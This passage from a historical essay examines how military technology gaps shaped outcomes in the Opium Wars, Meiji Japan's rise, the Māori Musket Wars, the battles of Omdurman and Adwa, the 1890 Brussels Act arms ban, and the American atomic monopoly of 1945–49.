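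The Daoguang emperor learned of all this late because his own officials misled him. Lin reported the defeat of November 1839 as a victory, and did the same after a skirmish near Macao the following August. The emperor understood the danger only when the British fleet appeared off Tientsin, on the approach to Beijing. He dismissed Lin. When Lin's successor offered to give up Hong Kong, the emperor sentenced him to death, then later commuted the sentence to banishment. These punishments gave other officials good reason to keep reporting victories, and Britain benefited from the deception without having planned it.

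The British won the war by cutting a supply route. Beijing depended on grain from the Yangtze valley, which barges carried north along the Grand Canal. At Chinkiang, where the canal meets the river, about 7,000 British troops overwhelmed nearly 3,000 defenders and then threatened Nanking. The court asked for peace that August. Britain did not try to govern China, which its force of 12,000 men could never have done.

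### Where the gap came from

In *Ways of War*, a summary of the research behind his book *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Tonio Andrade finds that China stayed ahead of the West, or level with it, until well into the eighteenth century. This contradicts historians' older view that China invented gunpowder and left Europe to perfect it. The Chinese general Qi Jiguang, who died in 1588, drilled his musketeers in techniques that seem to have reached European armies about forty years later. In 1662 a Chinese army drove the Dutch out of their main fort on Taiwan. But the Qing dynasty, which had ruled since 1644, became so dominant that by 1839 China had enjoyed nearly a century of relative peace. Andrade thinks its armies decayed because they had no equal to fight.

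Industry then widened the gap. Marginal Revolution's *Why did the British surpass China in matters military?* (2016) quotes Andrade's account of how steam engines bored British cannon and mixed and sorted gunpowder, while ironworks made stronger metal for muskets. He adds that many of the innovations that helped the British most had nothing to do with steam. In gunnery, for example, the English mathematician Benjamin Robins measured the speed of a musket ball in the 1740s by firing it into a heavy pendulum, and European artillerymen learned to calculate what they had once judged by eye.

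Peace only partly excuses the Qing's military weakness. *Age of Gunpowder*, a review of Andrade's book, points out that the Qing had warnings. Their second campaign in Nepal, in 1791 and 1792, went poorly, and in 1809 and 1810 they had to ask the British and the Portuguese for help against pirates in the South China Sea. Yet from the 1760s to the 1840s the government did almost nothing to modernise its army or navy, and its military spending was a fraction of Britain's, both per person and as a share of the economy. The review attributes this to negligence and arrogance as well as peace, which is fair, since the earlier setbacks had already shown that the Qing forces were out of practice.

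In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Philip Hoffman dates the European lead earlier than Andrade does. He argues that Europeans dominated gunpowder technology by the eighteenth century, and that ordinary military competition cannot explain why. He attributes their dominance to a tournament among European rulers, a contest in which the winner takes the whole prize and the contestants therefore spend enormous sums trying to win.

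Begovic (2016), reviewing Hoffman's book, explains that a ruler in the model goes to war when the prize is worth more than the cost of losing plus the costs of fighting, some fixed and some growing with the campaign. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of the same book, lists the conditions under which such rulers fight often and spend heavily. The prize must be valuable, the political cost of mobilising must be low, and the rivals must have similar resources, similar weapons and a similar ability to raise money and men. For the spending to improve guns, rulers must also use gunpowder weapons heavily, learn from each war and face few obstacles to adopting innovations.

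A simple contest shows why a dominant power stops the process. Suppose two rulers compete for a prize, each wins with a probability equal to his share of their combined military effort, and each picks the effort that gains him most. If effort costs both the same, each spends a quarter of the prize's value, wins half the time and comes out a quarter of the prize ahead on average, before the fixed cost of having an army. If effort costs one ruler three times as much as it costs the other, he wins one time in four and comes out only a sixteenth of the prize ahead. He then does better to submit unless his army's fixed cost is smaller than that. If he submits, the stronger ruler has nobody to fight, and neither of them pays for better guns.

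China under the Qing fits this well. Its traditional enemies were also horsemen from the northern steppe, against whom slow, heavy guns were of limited use. Japan fits too. Its warlords used muskets in huge numbers in the late sixteenth century, but the Tokugawa family unified the country soon after 1600, and for two centuries its military rulers, the shoguns, had no rival worth arming against.

Neither account covers every case. India had plenty of guns and was at war for much of the eighteenth century, yet its rulers still hired Europeans to train their troops, which counts against Andrade because it shows that frequent war was not enough. Hoffman's account has trouble with Qi Jiguang, who improved musketry in an empire that already dominated its neighbours. Japan fits both accounts, since it was at peace and lacked rivals. On either account, the lead that Britain brought to Canton had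 taken a century or more to build.

### What China lost and what it built

The Treaty of Nanking of 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, opened Canton, Shanghai and three other ports to trade, and required China to pay 21 million silver dollars. Further treaties over the next two years let British, American and French consuls try their own citizens in China, a privilege called extraterritoriality. They also fixed China's tariffs at a low rate that it could not raise alone, and let each power claim any privilege that China granted to another.

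Britain and France attacked again in 1856, occupied Beijing in 1860 and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. China had to open about ten more ports, admit foreign ships to the Yangtze and foreign diplomats to the capital, and cede Kowloon, opposite Hong Kong. The opium trade became legal. Russia gained more land than Britain or France, and did so without a war. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) explains that the Qing gave up 600,000 square kilometres north of the Amur River in 1858 to avoid fighting on two fronts.

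In the same years, China suffered the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), which had mostly domestic causes and killed at least 20 million people. The court defeated the rebels only by letting provincial officials raise their own armies and keep more of the taxes they collected, and the provinces never gave all of that power back.

From 1861 these officials led a movement they called Self-Strengthening. They built arsenals, shipyards and steel mills, founded naval academies, translated Western works of science and set up steamship and telegraph companies. Koyama and colleagues judge that the movement mostly adopted Western weapons and changed society far less than Japan's reforms did. Conservative officials called the reformers traitors. In 1877, amid local unrest, the authorities tore up China's first working railway, 14.5 kilometres of track near Shanghai. In 1884 French warships took less than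 an hour to destroy the squadron built at the Fuzhou shipyard.

By then Li Hongzhang, the governor-general responsible for the northern coast, was assembling the Beiyang Fleet, the strongest of China's four modern navies. It had two German-built battleships larger than any ship Japan owned. But when China and Japan went to war over Korea in 1894, Japan had faster ships and quicker-firing guns. At the Yalu River on 17 September the Chinese lost five warships and the Japanese none. The other Chinese fleets largely stayed out of the war. The following February the Japanese took the forts at the Beiyang base of Weihaiwei from the land, turned some of the captured guns on the ships in the harbour, and forced the fleet to surrender.

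Both navies had bought ships from Europe, so the difference lay in their officers, ammunition supply and dockyards, and in whether each government could send all its forces to the same war. This result fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory well.

In the peace of 1895, China gave up Taiwan and agreed to pay 200 million taels of silver, more than two years of the central government's revenue. Foreigners also gained the right to open factories in the treaty ports. In 1900, after the court supported an uprising against foreigners, eight powers invaded and occupied Beijing. The settlement of 1901 required China to pay another 450 million taels, with interest, over 39 years and to let foreign troops guard the route from the capital to the sea. China remained a sovereign state, but foreign powers controlled its tariffs and parts of its cities. Britain and the United States kept their consular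 courts in China until 1943.

China's share of world output also fell. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it at about 33 per cent in 1820, 17 per cent in 1870 and 9 per cent in 1913. Almost all of the decline came from growth elsewhere, chiefly in Europe and North America, rather than from foreign attacks reducing China's output. On the same estimates, China produced slightly more in 1913 than in 1820, while world output roughly quadrupled. If China's output had not grown at all, its share would have fallen to about 8 per cent.

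China's defeats only partly explain why it did not grow too. The indemnities took money that the government might have invested, and the treaties stopped it from protecting new industries with tariffs. But the Taiping war did more harm to output than the British did, and British income per head was already nearly three times China's in 1820, before the first war between them. All these figures are rough, especially those for 1820. Japan industrialised under very similar treaties, which is the best reason to doubt that the treaties alone kept China poor.

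### Japan from Perry to Tsushima

The two countries started out about equally poor. Maddison's estimates of GDP per head in 1850, reproduced in Croaking Cassandra's *China and Japan* (2019), are 679 dollars for Japan and 650 for China, at 1990 prices.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers. He carried a letter asking for trade and decent treatment of shipwrecked sailors. He said he would return for the answer, and did so in February 1854 with a larger squadron. The shogun's government, which had no modern navy, opened two ports. Treaties with five Western powers in 1858 opened more, put foreigners under their own consuls' courts and took away Japan's control of its tariffs.

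Some Japanese still hoped to drive the foreigners out by force. The domain of Choshu fired on Western ships in the strait of Shimonoseki, and a fleet from four countries destroyed its batteries in 1864. A British squadron had bombarded the chief city of Satsuma, another powerful domain, in 1863 after Satsuma men killed an English merchant. Both domains concluded that they needed Western guns and ships, and bought them. Their armies overthrew the shogun in 1868 in the name of the young emperor, who took the reign name Meiji.

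The new government transformed Japan within ten years. In 1871 it abolished some 260 domains, whose lords had kept their own soldiers and collected their own taxes. In 1872 it decreed compulsory schooling and opened a railway from Tokyo to Yokohama. It introduced conscription in 1873, and a land tax payable in cash, which gave it a steady income. In 1876 it stopped paying hereditary stipends to the samurai, the warrior class, and forbade them to wear swords. Peasants rioted against conscription and the schools. In 1877 the samurai of Satsuma, who had helped put the government in power, rebelled, and a largely conscript army defeated them.

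Japan hired foreigners to teach much of this. French and then German officers trained the army, and British officers trained the navy. A French engineer designed the state silk mill at Tomioka, which opened in 1872 with French women teaching the Japanese workers. The government paid some of these experts more than its own ministers and replaced them with Japanese as soon as it could. The government's early factories often lost money, and in the 1880s it sold many of them to private owners. By 1894 Japan had more than 3,000 kilometres of railway, while China, with about 35 times the land, had a few hundred.

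Britain agreed in July 1894 to give up its consular courts in Japan, and the other powers followed. The change took effect in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Britain signed just before Japan's war with China, so Japan's victory cannot explain the British decision. Japan had spent years writing a constitution and Western-style legal codes, partly to remove the excuse that foreigners could not trust its courts.

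In 1904 Japan attacked Russia, its rival for Korea and Manchuria. At Tsushima in May 1905 it destroyed most of a Russian fleet that had sailed halfway round the world, killing nearly 5,000 Russians and losing three torpedo boats and about 120 men. The war on land was much closer. Japan lost tens of thousands of men taking Port Arthur, and by the time it made peace it had nearly run out of money, much of it borrowed in London and New York. Japan defeated the Russian fleet about half a century after it had yielded to four American warships, but it still relied on foreign shipyards. All four of its battleships at Tsushima were built in Britain, and it began building its first battleship at home only that year.

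Japan used its new strength against its neighbours. In 1876, while foreigners in Japan still answered only to their own consuls, it sent warships to Korea and obtained the same privilege for Japanese there. After the treaty of 1895, it fought for months to occupy Taiwan. It made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910. Japan ruled Korea and Taiwan until 1945, a heavier domination than any the Western powers had imposed on Japan.

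### Why Japan caught up and China did not

In 1800 China had more central authority than Japan, so central authority cannot fully explain their different responses. A single bureaucracy, chosen by examination, governed the Qing empire, while Japan's lords ran their own domains. That division even helped Japan, since Satsuma and Choshu could rearm and then remove a failing government. The direction of change mattered more. Japan centralised after 1868, just as the Qing were losing control of their provinces, and in 1894 Li Hongzhang fought Japan with what was close to a regional navy.

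Japan had the advantage of a warning from Chinese accounts of the Opium War, which soon arrived and inspired illustrated books there, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures. The men who met Perry therefore had some idea of what might happen if they refused him. Much of China barely noticed the war. Japan was also lucky in its timing, since the Crimean War and then the American Civil War occupied the powers most likely to press it. But China began to rearm in 1861, seven years before the Meiji government existed, so a late start does not explain why China was behind Japan in 1894.

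Koyama and colleagues emphasise size. In their model, a government's hold weakens with distance from its centre. A threat on one side encourages centralisation, as the steppe nomads did in northern China. Serious threats on several sides pull a large state apart, because one centre cannot manage every front. The Qing faced European navies on the coast and Russia by land, and in 1874 their leading statesmen argued over which frontier to defend first. A smaller state is limited more by its resources than by its reach, so it gains by pooling those resources under one government, provided it survives long enough. Koyama and colleagues think Korea and Vietnam were too weak to survive that long.

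The theory accounts for the two-front problem, which was real, but it sets no threshold in advance for "too small". Siam was smaller and poorer than Japan but stayed independent, perhaps because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. Two countries are also a very small sample for testing a theory.

The difference in size between China and Japan may have mattered long before Western warships arrived. Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's Little Divergence*, argue that a ruler of a vast territory cannot watch his officials closely, so he has to keep taxes low to stop them from squeezing the peasants into revolt. They find that Qing China taxed less per head than Tokugawa Japan and provided fewer local public goods. The Meiji reformers thus took over a population already used to paying for government. A review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* likewise traces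 many of the foundations of the Meiji reforms to the Tokugawa period.

The most familiar explanation is that Japan changed its institutions while China wanted only Western weapons. China's defeat in the war of 1894 supports this, since China had the weapons by then. But this explanation doesn't show why Japan was more willing to change. Some Chinese officials, including Li, wanted to develop their country as much as the Japanese did, and the Japanese public also resisted reform.

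The Qing, however, had more to lose from reform. They were a Manchu dynasty ruling a Chinese majority, and they relied on officials who owed their careers to examinations in the Confucian classics. When the young Guangxu emperor issued a series of Meiji-style decrees in 1898, his aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, confined him to his palace and cancelled most of them after about a hundred days. After the occupation of Beijing she adopted many of the same reforms herself, including new schools and an army with modern training. In October 1911 soldiers of that army mutinied at Wuchang, province after province declared independence, and within four months the last emperor had abdicated. Reform had brought down the dynasty, as the conservatives had feared. It had cost the shogun and the samurai their positions too, but in Japan the men who ordered it had already seized power, and many of the samurai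 who lost their stipends found work in the new army, police and ministries.

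## New Zealand, Sudan and Ethiopia: who could buy the guns

China and Japan both bought European battleships, but only Japan learned to run a navy with them. Muskets and rifles were much easier to adopt because they required only powder, bullets and practice, not a dockyard. In the nineteenth century, traders would sell them to almost anybody who could pay. A people without factories could therefore close a gap in small arms within a few years if it found a seller in time.

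### Hongi Hika's muskets

The first Māori known to have taken muskets into battle lost. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui in the far north of New Zealand, the Ngāti Whātua tribe, who had only clubs and other hand weapons, ambushed a war party from the neighbouring Ngāpuhi tribe, who had some muskets, and attacked while they were reloading. The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika survived by hiding in a swamp but lost two brothers and an uncle, according to his profile on NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history site. By 1815 he was convinced that muskets would work if enough men had them.

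Hongi was well placed to get muskets. He guaranteed the safety of European ships in the Bay of Islands, so more of them came, and he protected a mission station there. The missionaries angered him by refusing to sell guns, but they sold iron tools, which helped his people grow potatoes and flax to trade with ships' crews. Keane's *Musket wars* puts the price of one musket in 1820 at 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. That year Hongi sailed to England to help compile a Māori dictionary, and met George IV. On the way home he traded most of his royal presents in Sydney for 300 muskets, which would have cost him about 60,000 baskets of potatoes in New Zealand.

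Ngāpuhi had already raided far to the south in 1818, destroying 50 villages and taking about 2,000 captives. With the new muskets, Hongi defeated tribes around Auckland in 1821, at Thames and in the Waikato in 1822, and on an island in Lake Rotorua in 1823. In 1825 he defeated Ngāti Whātua, avenging Ngāpuhi's earlier defeat at Moremonui. His men fired in massed volleys at opponents who fought hand to hand. Retreating into a fortified village, or pā, did not save those opponents. Ngāpuhi also lost many men.

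At first, Ngāpuhi's lead helped them extend it. Hongi put his captives to work growing potatoes and dressing flax, which he traded for more muskets, and he used those to take more captives. This might have gone on for much longer if traders had sold only to Ngāpuhi, but they sold to anyone. Te Rauparaha, the leader of Ngāti Toa, moved his whole people south to the coast near Kapiti Island, partly because he expected to buy muskets more easily there. Keane describes how each tribe strained its economy to buy hundreds of muskets, then went back to normal production once it had enough. A second musket is of little use to a warrior, so the tribes that armed first stopped pulling ahead while later buyers kept gaining.

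Defenders also adapted their forts to muskets. In a musket pā, the outer fence only slowed attackers down, while the defenders fired from a trench behind an inner fence. Some hung bundles of green flax on the walls to deaden shot. In 1832 Waikato tribes drove off a Ngāpuhi invasion. *War, migration, and change*, a history by the national museum, Te Papa, dates the uneasy truces between tribes to around 1830, when almost all of them had muskets. The Ngāpuhi advantage lasted from about 1818 to the early 1830s. It declined partly because Hongi died in 1828 and no other chief could raise as many warriors.

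Ngāpuhi gained revenge and labour from the raids but did not govern the places they raided. Other tribes took land. Waikato expelled several tribes from their region, and Ngāti Toa conquered much of the South Island until its main tribe, Ngāi Tahu, got muskets as well. These gains outlasted the advantage in weapons that produced them, because the Native Land Court, which the British colonial government later set up, recognised tribal boundaries as they stood in 1840.

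Keane estimates that about 20,000 people died from direct and indirect causes, but says the true number is unknown. Other estimates go as high as 40,000. NZHistory puts the total population at perhaps 100,000, so even the lower figure means that about one person in five died.

The historian Angela Ballara doubts that muskets caused the wars. The quarrels were old and custom demanded that people settle them, so in her view they would have fought anyway, with fewer deaths. She and James Belich, another historian, give more weight to the potato. For ritual reasons, men had to grow the traditional sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow potatoes. That freed warriors to fight for longer and gave them food to march on. This explains well why the wars spread so far, but it explains less well why Ngāpuhi won nearly everywhere between 1818 and 1825, since their victims could plant potatoes too.

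### The Chatham Islands in 1835

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, nearly 800 kilometres south-east of New Zealand, and numbered about 2,000 at their peak. Centuries earlier a chief named Nunuku had forbidden killing, and they still kept his law. Sealers brought diseases after 1800, and *Chatham Islands*, in New Zealand's official encyclopedia Te Ara, estimates that fewer than 1,700 Moriori were alive by 1835.

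The conquerors of the Moriori were refugees from the Musket Wars. In the 1820s Waikato tribes armed with muskets had driven several peoples of Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island, south to Cook Strait. Two of these, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, heard from Māori who had visited the Chathams that the islands had plenty of food and the inhabitants had no weapons. In November 1835 they seized a trading ship, the *Rodney*, which carried about 900 of them across in two voyages. Many were ill when they landed, and the Moriori nursed them.

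When the invaders began to claim the land, a thousand Moriori men met to decide what to do. Davis and Solomon report in their history of the Moriori for Te Ara that the younger men wanted to fight, arguing that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods. The Moriori kept it, and the invaders attacked them in their villages. Māori accounts put the dead at around 300, about a sixth of the population, while Te Ara's separate account of the islands puts them at more than 200, between a fifth and a sixth of the Moriori.

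The invaders enslaved the survivors. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, from killing, imported disease and what they called *kongenge*, a despair that people died of. In 1862 there were 101 Moriori left. Britain had annexed the islands in 1842 but did nothing about the slavery until a magistrate ended it in 1863. In 1870 the Native Land Court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to Māori because they had conquered it before 1840, although most of the conquerors had gone home to Taranaki. The New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* (2021) records that only 31 Moriori lived on the main island by 1901.

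Because the Moriori chose not to fight, nobody can tell how much the guns contributed. A thousand men without weapons or experience of war would probably have lost even to invaders without guns, but the invaders were few and were ill when they arrived. The case is better evidence of how far the damage from an arms race can spread. The losers in New Zealand were still far better armed than people who had never joined the race, and the Moriori had only weeks to respond, no one to sell them guns, and a law against using them.

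New Zealand schools later taught, falsely, that the Moriori had died out. The New Zealand Government's *Moriori Deed of Settlement Summary* (2020) lists 872 adults and 860 children on the tribal register, about as many Moriori as were alive in 1835. But Te Kāhui Māngai, a government directory of tribes, lists 1,200 registered members for August of the same year. The settlement between the Moriori and the Crown, which took legal effect in 2022, included an apology, some land and 18 million New Zealand dollars.

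### Quinine, steamers and rifles

Anyone who bought muskets like Hongi's in 1820 was almost as well armed as a European infantryman. *Imperialism and War Technology*, an essay on Western conquest, notes that until the 1830s the British army used a musket much like the one its soldiers had fired at Blenheim in 1704. By the 1890s such muskets were obsolete. Breech-loading rifles, which were loaded from the rear of the barrel, let a man lying behind cover fire several accurate shots a minute, and the Maxim machine gun fired about ten a second.

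The historian Daniel Headrick centred *The Tools of Empire* (1981) on such inventions. Historians had written at length about why Europeans wanted colonies in the nineteenth century, and he asked how they had become able to take them so cheaply. His best example is Africa, where Europeans had traded on the coasts for four centuries but seldom lived long inland because malaria killed them. In 1832 a British expedition took steamers up the Niger, and 39 of its 48 Europeans died. In 1854 the members of another Niger expedition took quinine every day, and all came back. Steamers then carried men and guns up the rivers, Europeans won battles with breech-loading rifles, and railways and telegraph cables made it affordable to hold the territory.

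This explains the timing of the conquests better than any change in European greed does. However, according to a review of the book on the blog Restating the Obvious (2017), Headrick saw information and organisation as the decisive advantage, and the savings from technology were already shrinking before Ethiopia's victory in 1896. In a later book, according to a review in Connections, he called steam power and medicine "necessary but not sufficient" for Western success.

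### Omdurman and Adwa

Two battles, thirty months apart and in neighbouring countries, show what difference a supplier could make.

Sudan drove out its Egyptian rulers in the 1880s under a religious leader known as the Mahdi, whose followers captured thousands of breech-loading rifles and some modern artillery from Egyptian armies. They could not replace these weapons because Britain and Egypt held the Nile to the north and Sudan's main port on the Red Sea, and their homemade cartridges were weak. When General Herbert Kitchener marched on their capital, Omdurman, in 1898, the Mahdists' rifles were fifteen years old and most of their men carried spears and swords.

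Kitchener had about 26,000 men, two-thirds of them Egyptian and Sudanese, along with ten gunboats, 44 Maxim guns and a supply railway that his engineers had laid across the desert. On 2 September the Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa Abdullahi, sent some 52,000 men against him over open ground in daylight. Hardly any of them reached his lines. Nearly 11,000 Mahdists died, and Kitchener lost 48 men. Winston Churchill, who rode in a cavalry charge that day and wrote a history of the war, put the cost of the whole reconquest at about 2.4 million Egyptian pounds, half of it for railways. Britain then ruled Sudan, nominally together with Egypt, until 1956.

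Menelik II of Ethiopia spent years buying arms before he had to fight a European army. He paid with ivory, gold, coffee and tribute from provinces he had conquered. Italy, one of his main suppliers, wanted him as a client ruler. In 1889 it signed a treaty of friendship with him and lent him money, part of which he took in rifles and cartridges. The Italian text of the treaty made Ethiopia an Italian protectorate, but the Amharic text did not. Menelik repudiated the treaty in 1893 and kept buying arms from the French, who were glad to frustrate Italy. Russia also sent weapons.

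Menelik also saw that rifles would be of little use if he depended on foreigners for bullets. According to African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa*, he hired a Swiss engineer, Alfred Ilg, because Switzerland had no coast or colonies, so a Swiss citizen had no reason to betray him. Ilg set up an ammunition factory in Addis Ababa.

On 1 March 1896 General Oreste Baratieri advanced on Menelik's camp near Adwa with about 17,000 men and 56 artillery pieces. The Ethiopian army had an estimated 70,000 to 120,000 men, most of them with firearms, and about 40 artillery pieces. The Italian brigades lost touch with each other in the mountains overnight, and the Ethiopians destroyed them one after another. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died, more than a third of the force, and the Ethiopians captured about 3,000. Between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians died. In October Italy signed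 a treaty at Addis Ababa that recognised Ethiopia's independence, but it kept its coastal colony of Eritrea.

Menelik only needed weapons good enough for his larger army to beat the Italians, even if theirs were better. A rule that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives a rough idea of how good that is. When both sides use aimed fire, an army's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers. If Menelik had 100,000 men to Baratieri's 17,000, each Italian had to be about 35 times as effective as each Ethiopian to make the battle even. At Omdurman, where the Khalifa had twice as many men as Kitchener, each of Kitchener's men had to be only four times as effective. The rule assumes that everyone can shoot at everyone else. That was not true in the mountains at Adwa, and it was even less true of spearmen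 who never got within reach of the enemy, so the real odds at Omdurman were worse for the Khalifa than the rule suggests.

Guns do not explain all the difference. Baratieri advanced with poor maps and under pressure from his prime minister to win a victory, whereas Kitchener spent two years building his supply line. If the generals had changed places, Italy might have avoided a disaster, though it is hard to see how 17,000 men could have conquered a country with 100,000 armed men.

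### The Brussels Act

European governments understood that their lead in Africa depended on who sold which weapons there. In July 1890 they agreed to stop the sale of modern guns on the continent. The treaty was mainly about ending the slave trade. The *General Act for the repression of the African slave trade*, in U.S. Statutes at Large, lists seventeen signatories, including the Ottoman Empire, Persia and Zanzibar. The text in The London Gazette gives a humanitarian reason for the arms clauses, saying that firearms fuelled slave raids and wars between Africans, and that African populations could not survive unless the arms trade was restricted.

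Those clauses covered the continent from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south, which includes both Omdurman and Adwa. Importers had to store all firearms in public warehouses, and officials were not to release rifles, magazine guns or breech-loaders. They could still release ordinary gunpowder and flintlocks, the kind of gun in use in 1820. The treaty therefore restricted guns by their performance, as American limits on AI chip sales restrict chips today. Travellers could carry modern guns for their own defence, and governments, which in most of the zone were European, could arm their own forces.

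The ban's effect in Sudan is hard to judge because the Khalifa's enemies already held most of the routes into the country. In Ethiopia the ban largely failed. By August 1893 Menelik had joined the treaty, so he too could claim a government's right to arm its forces. He told the European powers that he needed imported arms to suppress the slave trade, according to a British official letter in the Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'*. The letter's writer plainly feared what Menelik might do with the arms. Another letter in the Qatar Digital Library admits that Britain's own past dealings in arms for Ethiopia might have broken an understanding with France.

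Each power had a reason to cheat, because it could gain a friend in Ethiopia by selling while the others held back. The easiest route in was through the French port of Djibouti. A British report, also in the Qatar Digital Library, found that there was no real effort there to stop smuggling and that large consignments of arms were arriving for Menelik. Britain, France and Italy did not agree on how to control the traffic until 1906, ten years after Adwa. Under that agreement, they would allow arms through only when the Ethiopian government asked for them by name and quantity and certified that they were not for resale.

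Forty years after Adwa, Ethiopia lost to Italy. Italy invaded in October 1935 with several hundred aircraft and dropped mustard gas, which it had promised by treaty not to use. Ethiopia had about a dozen aeroplanes, few of them fit to fly. It was too poor to buy an air force and would have needed years to train one. In the months before the invasion, Britain and France had also refused to sell arms to either side, which hurt only Ethiopia because it had no arms factories. The Italians entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, and Mussolini declared Ethiopia part of his empire. The Ethiopian government later claimed that the war and occupation had killed 760,000 people, a figure historians cannot confirm. Ethiopian fighters held out in the countryside until Britain, by then at war with Italy, sent troops to help them, and the emperor Haile Selassie returned to Addis Ababa on 5 May 1941.

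## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Menelik armed Ethiopia by buying rifles from Italy's rivals, but in 1945 no country could buy an atomic bomb. The United States tested the first one that July, destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August, and remained the only country with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American industry, undamaged by the war, also made nearly half of the world's manufactured goods. The United States had as good a chance as any state has had to turn a lead in one weapon into command over its rivals, but in those four years the Soviet Union put communist governments in power across Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

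### The size of the arsenal

For most of that time the Americans had very few bombs. The official figures below come from the US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The higher ones come from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a reference work of historical statistics.

| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
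|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Much of the difference may come from counting at different times of year. A later official fact sheet, *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), gives the number of weapons at the end of the fiscal year, which in the 1940s fell on 30 June. If the older official figures do the same, Gartner's may be for the following December.

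Even the lower figures overstate how many bombs the United States could have dropped at short notice. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the armed forces lacked teams to assemble the few bombs they had, and when President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, he "looked grim and gray". Planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but the official count did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

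Each of the early bombs weighed about five tons, and 39 men needed two days to assemble one. Until 1948 only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry them, all in a single group in New Mexico. They could not reach Soviet targets from there and return, so the first war plan, in 1946, relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India. The crews were also badly prepared. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice night attack on Dayton, Ohio, and later wrote that not one aircraft had finished the mission as briefed. The crews had old maps and captured German photographs of targets in the Soviet Union.

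It was also unclear what the bombs would achieve if they hit. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that planners reused target lists from the Second World War, which included oil, tanks and ball bearings. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might strengthen people's will to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that the committee did not expect the attack to defeat the Soviet Union, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote this assumption into their next emergency war plan. Meanwhile the Red Army could have overrun much of Western Europe.

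Few people knew any of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law governing atomic energy, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

### What the monopoly obtained

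The atomic bomb had its clearest success before the Cold War began, when Japan surrendered within days of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But Japan was already close to defeat, and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it.

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, jokingly asked whether he had one in his pocket, and conceded nothing. Bulgaria had postponed an election in August after Western protests, and Hiroshima may have influenced that decision, but the communist-led coalition won the vote in November anyway. Communists took full control of Poland in 1947 and Czechoslovakia in February 1948. The bomb may even have made Stalin more stubborn, since giving way would have suggested that it frightened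 him.

Iran looks more like an American success. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and stayed past the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946. The United States protested and supported Iran's complaint at the United Nations, and the troops left by May. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one. Iran's prime minister had meanwhile promised the Soviets an oil concession, which gave Stalin a reason to leave that was unrelated to the atomic bomb. The Iranian parliament refused to ratify the concession once the troops had gone.

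The atomic monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviets closed the roads, railways and canals to the city's western sectors, where about two million people lived. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and the American and British air forces supplied the western sectors by air for eleven months, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The flights continued until September and delivered about 2.3 million tons in all. The Soviets harassed the transport aircraft but did not seriously try to shoot them down, and fear of an atomic war is one good explanation. The Americans were cautious too, and rejected a general's proposal to force an armed convoy through by road.

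*Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of coercion in nuclear crises, argues that nuclear superiority plays a small role, helping states that are the target of coercion, have weak conventional forces and have far more nuclear weapons than their challengers. Such states tend to threaten escalation only as a last resort. Berlin fits this account well, as the Western garrisons were tiny and could not have held the city. The monopoly probably helped the United States keep what it already had, and let it protect Western Europe with a much smaller army than it would otherwise have needed. It did not make the Soviets give up anything they thought important.

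### Do nuclear threats work?

A compellent threat is meant to make the target do something or give something up, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to stop it from acting. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, tested whether nuclear weapons help compellent threats succeed. They examined 210 such threats between 1918 and 2001, which make 242 pairs of challenger and target because some states threatened jointly. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and challengers without them 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent, against 33 per cent in all other cases.

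After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and past conflicts, they found no reliable difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. They argue that the bomb can destroy a city but not take one over, and that using it to win a minor dispute would harm the user far more than winning would help, so the target doesn't believe the threat.

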